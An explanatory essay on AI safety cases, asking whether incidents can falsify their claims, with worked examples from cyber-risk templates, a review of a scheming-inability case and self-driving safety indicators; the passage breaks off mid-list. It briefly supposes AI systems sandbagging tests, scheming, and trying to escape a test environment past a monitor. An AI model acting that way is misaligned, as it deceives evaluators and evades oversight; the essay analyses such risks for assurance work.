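# Can incidents falsify the claims in an AI safety case?

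## What a safety case claims, and how an incident could count against it

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated context. A developer or operator writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI system. A reviewer looks for faults in it, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. The conclusion of the whole argument is called the top-level claim. For an AI system it might be "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes from a published template. After release, an incident (an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside what people authorised) may contradict the claim, remove a reason for believing it, or leave it unaffected. Which of these happens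 depends a good deal on how the developer built the argument.

### The parts of the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case argues for an outcome rather than describing a process. After showing that it ran the best available tests, a developer must still explain why the results mean the system is safe enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

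The argument works by division. Under the top-level claim stand sub-claims, narrower statements that together imply it, and the division goes on until evidence such as a test result can support each statement directly. Most steps also need a side-claim, an assumption without which the step fails. Barrett and colleagues give a small hypothetical example. The claim is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. The sub-claims concern monitoring, revision of the safety case, and an emergency protocol. Suppose the seven days divide like this:

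1. Monitoring detects the new type of attack within three days.
2. Staff revise the safety case within another three.
3. The emergency protocol takes the system offline within one more.

The times for the three steps (three, three and one) add up to seven only if there is no delay between steps, so Barrett and colleagues state that assumption as a side-claim. The conclusion follows logically only with this side-claim, because otherwise all three sub-claims could be true while the system stayed online for two weeks. The claim about the emergency protocol is supported by a successful test of the protocol, and this step has its own side-claim that the test resembled real conditions.

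Every safety case also has a scope, which is the system version, users, safeguards and conditions it covers. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

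They also allow assumptions into the scope, for instance that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). If someone then finds a jailbreak, the case no longer applies, but nothing in it is false. If the developer had instead listed the safeguard's resistance as a claim, the case would now contain a false claim.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after a fire at King's Cross and a derailment at Clapham. Aviation uses them too. The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a complicated system know best how to reach it and should have to argue that they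 have. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 found that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

Buhl and colleagues were among the first to work out how safety cases might apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), as were Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace later developments in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues.

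Feakins and colleagues object that most work on frontier AI treats the safety case as a justification for a finished system, which counts as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. Aerospace engineers, they point out, trust an engine because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. If they are right, frontier AI safety cases are unusually vulnerable to incidents. Such a case depends on the quality of the developer's search, so an incident of a kind the search should have caught also casts doubt on other claims that rely on that search.

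### Why the harm is supposed not to happen

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by the reason each gives for expecting no catastrophe, and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot steal anything. In a control argument, he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is a person who does not steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is safe, which corresponds to relying on a credible AI adviser.

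An inability argument requires the strongest claim about what the system cannot do, because it has to hold even with every safeguard removed. In outline, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways the system could cause the harm. It then designs safer proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not cause the harm in those ways. Developers train the system further on those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and show that it still fails. They must also argue that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people who will try to misuse the system.

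Suppose that an AI system tries to reach a computer outside its test environment and a monitor stops it. The attempt refutes any argument that the system would never try. It does little to weaken a control argument, since the monitor worked. Its effect on an inability argument depends on whether the attempt would have succeeded with the monitor switched off. If an AI adviser had vouched for the system's behaviour, the attempt also counts against the adviser's reliability, and therefore against its assessments of every other system.

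In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability. They expected that developers would have to argue from safeguards or good behaviour instead as systems crossed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Methods of gathering evidence for those arguments were much less settled.

### Swans and probabilities

The idea that a claim should be open to refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He observed that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it. He based his test for science on this asymmetry, requiring a scientific theory to rule out some possible observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also required people to state in advance what would refute a theory, and objected when defenders rescued a failed theory by adding assumptions afterward. But he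 recognized that observers make mistakes, so one conflicting report never settles the matter by itself. Researchers have to agree to accept it, much as a jury agrees on a verdict. An incident report likewise has to be accepted before it can refute a claim in a safety case.

Some claims in safety cases, like the claim about swans, can be refuted by a single counterexample. Clymer and colleagues give the example "AI system weights won't leave the server" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model), which one confirmed copy elsewhere would refute. An incident can't strictly refute a claim that a risk is low. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If the system caused such an event in the first year, the developer's claim that the risk was below that threshold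 could still be true, because a tiny probability is not zero. But hardly anyone would go on believing the claim, since it implies that the chance of such an event that year was less than one in ten million.

Clymer and colleagues mention a looser possible limit, a 0.1% ceiling on the probability that a system causes a catastrophe during its deployment period. If a thousand independent deployments each had exactly that probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single catastrophe among them, though terrible, would therefore be very weak evidence against the 0.1% figure.

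An incident falsifies a claim if it contradicts the claim as stated, judged by a threshold agreed in advance. It weakens a claim if it lowers the confidence the claim deserves without contradicting it.

Confidence in a claim differs from the probability stated in the claim, and Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts a sunny day can say she is 95% confident if her past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty. The 95% measures how reliable her forecasts are, not how much sun there will be. Similarly, an incident may show that a developer's tests miss things, and so lower confidence in everything the developer concluded from them, even if the stated probability of harm is right.

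Barrett and colleagues also describe a choice that follows from this. A developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept that readers will have less confidence in that claim. Or it can make the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and argue for it with more confidence. A single harmful event would refute the stronger claim, while the weaker one at least includes a number that people can compare with the events they count. A claim of "no unacceptable risk" that doesn't define "unacceptable" can't be tested in either way.

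### What an incident does to a claim

If a new type of attack appears, the developer in the example has seven days to take its system offline. Suppose its staff detect the attack on the third day and take the system offline on the ninth. Barrett and colleagues word the claim as a limit on the total time to detect the attack and go offline, which the developer has exceeded. Shortly afterwards, they paraphrase it as seven days from detection, which the developer has met with a day to spare. Even in this toy example, someone has to decide when the seven days start before an incident can refute the claim.

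A less dramatic incident can undermine the argument for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If monitoring catches an attack in one day, the revision takes three, and the emergency protocol takes two days instead of the one the developer promised, the system is offline after six days. This is consistent with the seven-day claim but contradicts the sub-claim about the protocol. Allowing two days for the protocol brings the total permitted time to eight days, so the argument no longer establishes the seven-day claim, though the claim may still be true. If the same system reveals a customer's private data, that incident has no bearing on the seven-day claim, but it may contradict a claim about privacy.

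Safety engineers have terms for these differences. They call a reason for doubting an argument a defeater. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) distinguishes three kinds, using the example argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion. Harry has renounced his citizenship, so he is not British, wherever he was born.
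- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Harry was really born in London. The premise is false, and he may be British all the same.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to conclusion. Both of Harry's parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, so birth there did not make him British, though he may have become a citizen later.

Only the rebutting kind falsifies a claim, while the other two weaken the support for it. Usage varies a little. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a newer style of safety case, for example, has just two kinds and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting.

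Whether evidence rebuts or undercuts also depends on which claim is being considered. In the shutdown example, Barrett and colleagues imagine evidence that staff will not follow the emergency protocol under pressure. They describe this as potentially rebutting the side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. The same evidence undercuts the claim one level up, that the protocol works within its time limit, because a test under calm conditions no longer provides much support for it. Incidents probably matter most often in this way, by directly contradicting a small claim low in the argument and only weakening the large one at the top.

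The wording of the overall claim also matters. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as something that would contradict a claim of system safety. This is true if "safe" means free of hazards. But a system can have many hazards and still be acceptably safe, so finding one is at most a reason to re-examine a claim of acceptable safety.

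Goodenough and colleagues propose a simple measure of confidence in a claim. If reviewers have identified *n* defeaters, or reasons to doubt the claim, and eliminated *i* of them, confidence is *i*/*n*, which is a tally and not a percentage. An incident that raises a doubt nobody had listed could move a claim from 4/4 to 4/5, so confidence can fall without anyone refuting the claim. But the measure gives the same weight to a doubt that would prove the claim false and a doubt that would only leave it unproven. Goodenough and colleagues accept this because they aim to eliminate doubts before anyone relies on the system, but after an incident people need to know which kind of doubt it raised.

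### Withdrawing an approval

Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke certification immediately when evidence invalidates it. Buhl and colleagues want developers to track measurements after release and to name in advance the conditions that would require an update.

Neither proposal requires an incident to falsify the top-level claim. Reviewers presume a system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so an incident that removes a necessary support for that argument is enough to restore the presumption. A regulator who waits for the claim to be refuted shifts the burden of proof from the people who say the system is safe to the people who say it isn't.

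A developer has an interest in finding that an incident has no bearing on its safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way of recording doubts about a safety case, in which authors write down why they dismissed a defeater and what they assumed. Reviewers can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption stops holding.

An incident cannot count against a claim that is compatible with every outcome. Suppose the developer never defined "unacceptable" and, after a serious incident, replies that the harm was regrettable but the risk was acceptable. No fact about the incident could refute that reply. The regulator may still withdraw its approval out of caution or under public pressure, but it cannot cite the incident as evidence against the claim. The vagueness also hurts the developer if Popper was right that a claim gains support only from tests it might have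 failed, because years without an incident would then do nothing to confirm the claim.

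## Breaking "no unacceptable cyber risk" into narrower claims

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, divide the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" into narrower and narrower claims until test results can support them. Their template is an inability argument for a hypothetical system, and they offer it as a proof of concept. One branch of it, simplified, runs as follows:

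1. Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system would not make anyone better at conventional cyberattacks.
3. It could not make a technical non-expert better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply.
4. It could not raise a technical non-expert's score on a set of hacking exercises to the level of a more skilled attacker.
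5. In a particular test, the scores stayed below that level.

A technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, who is at home with computers but knows little or nothing about security.

### Decomposition and substitution

The argument moves down this list by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Goemans and colleagues split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, then split the conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. The developer can't have a data analyst attack a real power grid, so it tests the system on exercises and argues from the results.

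A decomposition needs a side-claim that the list of parts is complete. If a developer's risk models cover only phishing and malware, and the system helps with some other kind of attack, every sub-claim may still be true without establishing the overall claim. A substitution needs a side-claim that the substitute is representative of the original, because a system can do badly in the exercises and well in a real attack.

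### What would refute each claim

No event could refute the top-level claim until someone defines "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already done this by weighing the system's risks against its benefits. That weighing is a value judgement, and dividing the claim further will not remove it.

Another difficulty is that individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a developer identifies ten independent risk models, each with a 1% chance of leading to a serious attack in a given year, and regards anything up to 2% as acceptable. Every risk model passes, but the chance of at least one serious attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. When Goemans and colleagues combine cyber risk with other dangers, such as biological weapons, they include a side-claim that the total risk is also acceptable. In their example of a list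 of cyber risks, they simply assume it is.

A single attacker whom the system helped would not necessarily refute the claim about conventional attacks, because Goemans and colleagues define help, or "uplift", narrowly. They rank attackers in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state, and a system uplifts an attacker only if it makes them as effective as someone in a higher tier. A criminal who uses the system to send ten times as many fraudulent emails of the same quality stays in the same tier, so this would not refute the claim. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should deal with the number and scale of attacks, and with AI systems that attack on their own, an ability they considered speculative in 2024. Every risk model in the template begins with a human attacker, so an attack by a system acting without one would contradict only the side-claim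 that the risk models are complete.

For a single risk model, we can describe the refuting event in some detail. For example, a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare could use the system to break into a water company's network as competently as someone with one to three years' experience in security. The template calls that person a cybersecurity apprentice, one tier above the analyst. Investigators would have to find out who the analyst was and what she spent. They would also have to judge how well she would have done without the system, which the incident itself can't show.

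Goemans and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI systems. If a system was useless to beginners but saved an expert months of work, the claim about beginners would still be true, but the developer would have been wrong to infer anything about experts from it.

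The exercises in the template are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A computer can mark them because the contestant either finds the string or doesn't. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how people in each tier score without AI, preferably from experiments. The claim that the AI system couldn't raise a non-expert's score to apprentice level is then quite precise, and further testing could refute it.

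The claim at the bottom is the most precise in the argument. It concerns a test that has already taken place, so only a mistake in the testing or the records could make it false. If the scores stayed below apprentice level in March, a cyberattack in June doesn't change that. The attack would instead contradict one of the side-claims that connect the test to the outside world.

Most of the vagueness ends up in those side-claims. The developer has to assume that its list of risk models is complete, that the exercises resemble real attacks, and that the testers got the best possible performance out of the system. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the system may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may be unable to list them, and that commercial pressure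 could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly. If the data analyst succeeds in her attack after the system has failed the exercises, the developer learns that something connecting the exercises to real attacks was wrong, but not what it was.

### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

A developer can't design exercises for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues cover novel attacks with a separate claim that the system poses no risk of them. If that claim is taken literally, a single novel attack that depended on the system would refute it.

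The evidence Goemans and colleagues propose for this claim concerns monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown, the same three steps as in the seven-day example. None of it is relevant to whether the system could produce a novel attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template because it links the evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. If Goemans and colleagues had written out the argument, they would probably have had to weaken the claim.

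The evidence could support a claim about how quickly the developer will respond. Drills can test part of that claim before release, but only a real attack can show whether the monitoring detects something nobody was looking for. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that harm may arrive faster than the developer can react, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

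Barrett and colleagues use invented figures to show what a more testable version might look like. They combine the seven-day limit for detecting an attack and taking the system offline with a claim that a novel AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. They derive the second claim by substitution from the claim that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. A system still online on the eighth day would contradict the time limit, and a loss of $2 billion within the week would contradict the limit on harm.

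This version also has gaps. The historical record in the example measures time from detection, so it would exclude an attack that did most of its damage during a month when nobody noticed it. Barrett and colleagues note that their example counts only money. Past attackers did not have frontier AI, so the substitution works only if attacks that use frontier AI do damage no faster than earlier ones.

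Goemans and colleagues' definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap, although they regard the division as complete because the two are opposites by definition. A conventional attack uses well-understood, currently observed techniques, while a novel attack relies on speculative AI capabilities and currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. If someone used it with the system's help, the developer could argue that the attack fell outside both claims.

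### Whether to define "unacceptable" with a number

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they think that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that a number tied to test scores would look more rigorous than it is. They accept that words like "unacceptable" leave a lot of room for interpretation, but consider using them more honest for now.

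The alternative is a claim of the form that Barrett and colleagues describe, in which the probability of cyber misuse causing more than $X billion of harm, or more than Y deaths, is at most Z%. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might arrive at a related figure, the harm it should expect in a year. Their formula for expected harm is

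*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*a* is the number of attempts that attackers make each year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The integral gives the average chance of success by combining *p*(*t*), the probability that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has spent time *t* on it, with *f*(*t*), which describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* for a world with its AI assistant and for a world without it, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

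Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a year, that a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and that the assistant raises the average chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected harm rises from $20 million a year to $60 million, so the assistant adds $40 million. A developer whose limit on added harm was $50 million a year could release it. If an attack then succeeded in the first year, the estimate could still be right, because it implies an average of one success about every 17 years, and the first could come in any year.

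The inputs are also very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and advise caution wherever a safety case depends heavily on its details. Developers can compensate with cautious estimates, but if these are too cautious, the model will keep raising false alarms. This lends some support to Goemans and colleagues' view that giving a precise figure would be overpromising.

But their objection is to estimating a probability from test scores, and a developer can define unacceptable harm without doing that. It could announce that it would consider unacceptable any attack that did more than $1 billion of damage and could not have happened without the system. People would still argue about whether the system had been necessary for the attack, but the developer could no longer decide after $3 billion of damage that the risk had been acceptable all along.

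### Unclear claims in a published safety case

The same difficulties appear in a safety case for a real model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined one that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. The case concerns scheming (a system secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rather than cyberattacks by people, but it is still an inability argument. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such aims.

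Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. The reviewers found a partial definition in another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It excludes ordinary car crashes, includes the destruction of humanity, and leaves society to set the exact threshold between them. The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus on that threshold, so the developer has to define the term. For their own work, they adopted a definition based on a New York law and British government guidance. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

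The reviewers also could not tell which system the claim covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or it might include the tools, memory and other software that make it a working agent. They drew up a plausible system with eleven components, including its human supervisors, and concluded that Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. "Internal deployment" was also unclear, since it might mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

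These boundaries would affect whether an incident contradicts the claim. For example, engineers might give an agent built on the model more access than it needs, and the agent might bring down a cloud service that hospitals use. That would contradict a claim about the whole agent, but if the claim covered only the language model, Google DeepMind could blame the access permissions and leave the claim unchanged.

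The wording also varied within the paper. The diagram of the argument said that the model "could not" cause severe harm, while the abstract said it was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so. Much of the text discussed only harm through scheming, which the claim in the diagram did not mention. A disaster caused by the model's honest mistake would contradict the diagram but not the argument in the text. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

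The reviewers also called the phrase "even if misaligned" untestable. This may go too far, since researchers can train a model to have harmful aims and see what it manages to do. But they would need a side-claim that their model was similar enough to one that developed such aims by accident.

The reviewers could easily test one of the case's narrower claims against incidents that did not involve AI. Google DeepMind claimed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two incidents in which people caused severe harm without needing stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more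 than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code.

The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim as worded. The Knight Capital loss does not, because it was less than half of the $1 billion in the reviewers' definition. Google DeepMind could reply that it had sabotage in mind, and the surrounding text supports that reading. But then the claim should have been limited to sabotage, because an accident could refute it only if the wording was broader than the argument required.

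The reviewers judged Google DeepMind's case by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, though they were unsure whether anyone had used it for that purpose. They also praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They could find these faults only because the company had published its reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues find similar inconsistencies between the main proposals for frontier AI safety cases. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper was concerned with catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues also included a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. If a model gave someone a workable weapon design that he never used, this would count against a claim about the model's abilities but wouldn't affect a claim about deaths and damage. Feakins and colleagues ask who should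 decide which of these matters, and point out that a regulator assessing safety cases would need an answer.

### From inability to safeguards

Goemans and colleagues wrote about inability arguments because they were the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers in 2024 mostly relied on them. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues still thought these arguments might be adequate for the systems of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a plan to move from inability to safeguards once models have dangerous capabilities, as Buhl and colleagues expected developers would.

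OpenAI began to make that move for cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. A developer that does this can hardly base its safety case on the claim that the model couldn't help a data analyst perform like a junior security worker. It can still use inability arguments for weaker models.

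Testing can refute an inability argument without an incident. A score above the apprentice level in the exercises contradicts the claim directly, before the model is released or harms anyone. The exercises do have to be hard enough, because a model that solves all of them could be slightly or vastly better than they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for harder tests of cyber capability that keep pace with frontier systems.

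In their example of a safeguards argument, Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have already confirmed the dangerous capability, which rules out an inability argument. Their developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a certain amount of risk. A simplified version of the argument has four parts:

- The only way the assistant could add more risk than that is by helping novices with one particular kind of harm.
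- Tests by a red team give a cautious estimate of the risk for at least the next month.
- If the estimate starts to approach the limit, the developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

The red team records how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the results to estimate how many novices would give up. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The tests continue after release because far more people will then be looking for weaknesses.

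Events after release can contradict this argument at more points than they could contradict a test score from March. If an experienced criminal group used the assistant to cause harm above the limit, the claim that only help to novices matters would be false. If the developer took five weeks to respond to a warning, it would have broken its promise to respond within a month, even if no one was harmed. If novices regularly got past the safeguards faster than the red team had, the risk estimate would no longer look cautious.

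The one-month limit is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues check it against a simulation with example figures. In the simulation, the safeguards suddenly and completely fail, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, which gives the developer enough time to act. But they assume that a serious attempt takes a novice more than two weeks, and they warn that their approach is hard to justify for harms that happen quickly or need only a few requests to the assistant. Some cyberattacks are surely of that kind, so a developer can't simply reuse the one-month limit in a cyber safety case.

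### Rewording a safeguards claim

The table gives five versions of a claim about cyber safeguards, from the vaguest to the most testable. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Event that would refute it | What the rewording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards keep cyber risk at an acceptable level. | None, because the developer can call any outcome acceptable. | Nothing. It covers every kind of harm. |
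| With its safeguards, the assistant adds less than $50 million a year to the expected damage from novices' cyberattacks. | No single event, though repeated large losses would make the claim hard to believe. | Skilled attackers, and harm that people can't measure in money. |
| The safeguards stop novices from getting substantial help with cyberattacks. | One confirmed case of such help, once people agree on what "substantial" means. | Skilled attackers, and attacks that the system carries out on its own. |
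| In the first year after release, no novice will use the assistant in an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage. | One such attack, if investigators can establish who carried it out, what they used and what it cost. | Smaller attacks, failed attempts, and anything that happens after the first year. |
| Within 30 days of confirming that a safeguard has failed, the developer will repair it or restrict access. | A confirmed failure that the developer has neither repaired nor contained by day 31. | Damage during the 30 days, and failures that nobody confirms. |

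Anyone with access to the developer's records could check the last claim. The number of days each failure remained open could also serve as a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold. But the developer decides when it has confirmed a failure, so it can put off the deadline by investigating slowly. Measuring the deadline from the first credible report would close most of this loophole.

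A more serious problem is that the last claim is only loosely connected to harm. The developer could repair every failure within 30 days, and an attacker could still do $2 billion of damage on day ten. The developer could also miss the deadline by two months and, by luck, see no serious damage. To argue from prompt repairs to safety, the developer must also claim that attackers cannot do serious damage within 30 days of a safeguard failing. For cyberattacks, that may be the hardest part of the argument to defend.

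## Tying a claim to a measurement and a threshold

Outsiders can check a promise to repair every failed safeguard within 30 days because it contains a number. Engineers who build self-driving cars try to attach such numbers throughout a safety case. Their main guide is UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, issued in April 2020. It requires developers to keep checking the safety case against road data, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). Fratrik and Nneji (2020) told a mine-safety group that SPIs show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as the developer expected.

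*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI), which compares a measurement with a threshold to check a particular claim in the safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, helped to sharpen this definition. Suppose a developer claims that a car's front camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians within 30 metres. The metric is the share of pedestrians missed, and the threshold is 1%. The share has to be measured, for example from recordings that people have checked, rather than calculated from the design. If the camera misses 1.4%, the claim is false.

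Without the threshold, the developer would know only that the camera misses 1.4% of pedestrians. That might be harmless in a car with two other sensors that detect the pedestrians the camera misses, but dangerous in a car with none. To be an SPI, a metric must also be tied to a claim. A company may measure how smoothly its cars take corners and set a target for it, but if nothing in the safety case depends on smooth cornering, the measurement is an ordinary key performance indicator.

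Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, because the metric captures only some of the ways in which the claim could fail. Crossing the threshold falsifies the claim when the threshold is the limit that the claim itself states. If the developer claims a limit of 1% but sets an alarm at 0.5%, a reading of 0.7% crosses the threshold and weakens the claim but does not contradict it.

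### Budgeted claims and absolute ones

Koopman observes that a single incident does not necessarily refute a claim that allows for a certain rate of them. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, and a car has one after the fleet's first 20 million. This may be the one incident allowed, so the developer has to check the whole fleet's record to find out. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, therefore define an indicator by its exposure as well as its metric and threshold. One of their examples, for an aircraft that taxies by itself, allows no more than one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. An aircraft whose true rate was exactly one in a million would still fail this test about a quarter of the time by chance.

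A zero-tolerance claim allows no incidents. "Our cars never pass a school bus that has its stop arm out" is false after one confirmed case, no matter how many buses the cars have stopped for.

This difference mattered in a dispute about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By December 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer said that a software update had made the cars better than human drivers at this. That is a claim about a rate, but the school-bus law doesn't set an acceptable rate. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and that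 the company said the school-bus problem had injured nobody. All of this could be true even if the claim that the cars obey the school-bus law was false.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, had already imagined a more extreme case, in which automated vehicles halve road deaths but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They conclude that an acceptable total amount of harm is only one of several conditions a safe vehicle must meet.

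Developers have some reason to promise only a low rate of incidents, since a large fleet may eventually break any absolute rule. But an incident budget makes most sense when incidents happen independently, and every car in a fleet runs the same software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could determine that a stopped car was blocking the bus and drive it out of the way. The recall documents in that report describe a fault in the system's reasoning, which would recur wherever the same situation did. In such a case, the first incident deserves an investigation even if most of the budget is unused.

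### Indicators that move before anyone is hurt

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are supposed to give warning of it. SPIs for a self-driving car can measure several things:

- Losses, such as collisions or injuries per million kilometres. These are lagging indicators.
- Near misses and broken traffic rules, such as running a red light when nobody is crossing.
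- Mitigations that work less well than the safety case assumes. Suppose a car has two steering computers, and engineers expect each to fail once a year and take an hour to restart. If each really fails once a day, passengers may notice nothing, because the other takes over. But if the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at the same moment is 365², or about 133,000, times what the engineers assumed.
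- Surprises, such as an object that the car keeps reclassifying, first as a cyclist and then as a pedestrian. Frequent surprises suggest that the roads contain things the developer didn't prepare for.
- Fallbacks, meaning how often the car resorts to a backup and how often the backup works. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

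UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators on their own. They reveal a problem only after it has harmed someone, and serious accidents are too rare to give quick feedback. INGAA (2024), a trade association for American gas pipelines, likewise calls it "highly problematic" to judge contractors mainly by their recorded injury rates, although those rates remain popular because they are familiar and easy to compare.

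A leading indicator gives earlier evidence, but using one requires the extra assumption that it predicts harm. A car might hesitate around cyclists a hundred times a day and never hit one. UL 4600 recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the losses that followed, and adjusting the indicators to match. This is difficult for the harms that matter most, because there may be no losses to compare.

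### The argument for relying on indicators

Someone has to collect the measurements, work out what went wrong and act on it. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, set this out as a safety argument in its own right. Its top-level claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it:

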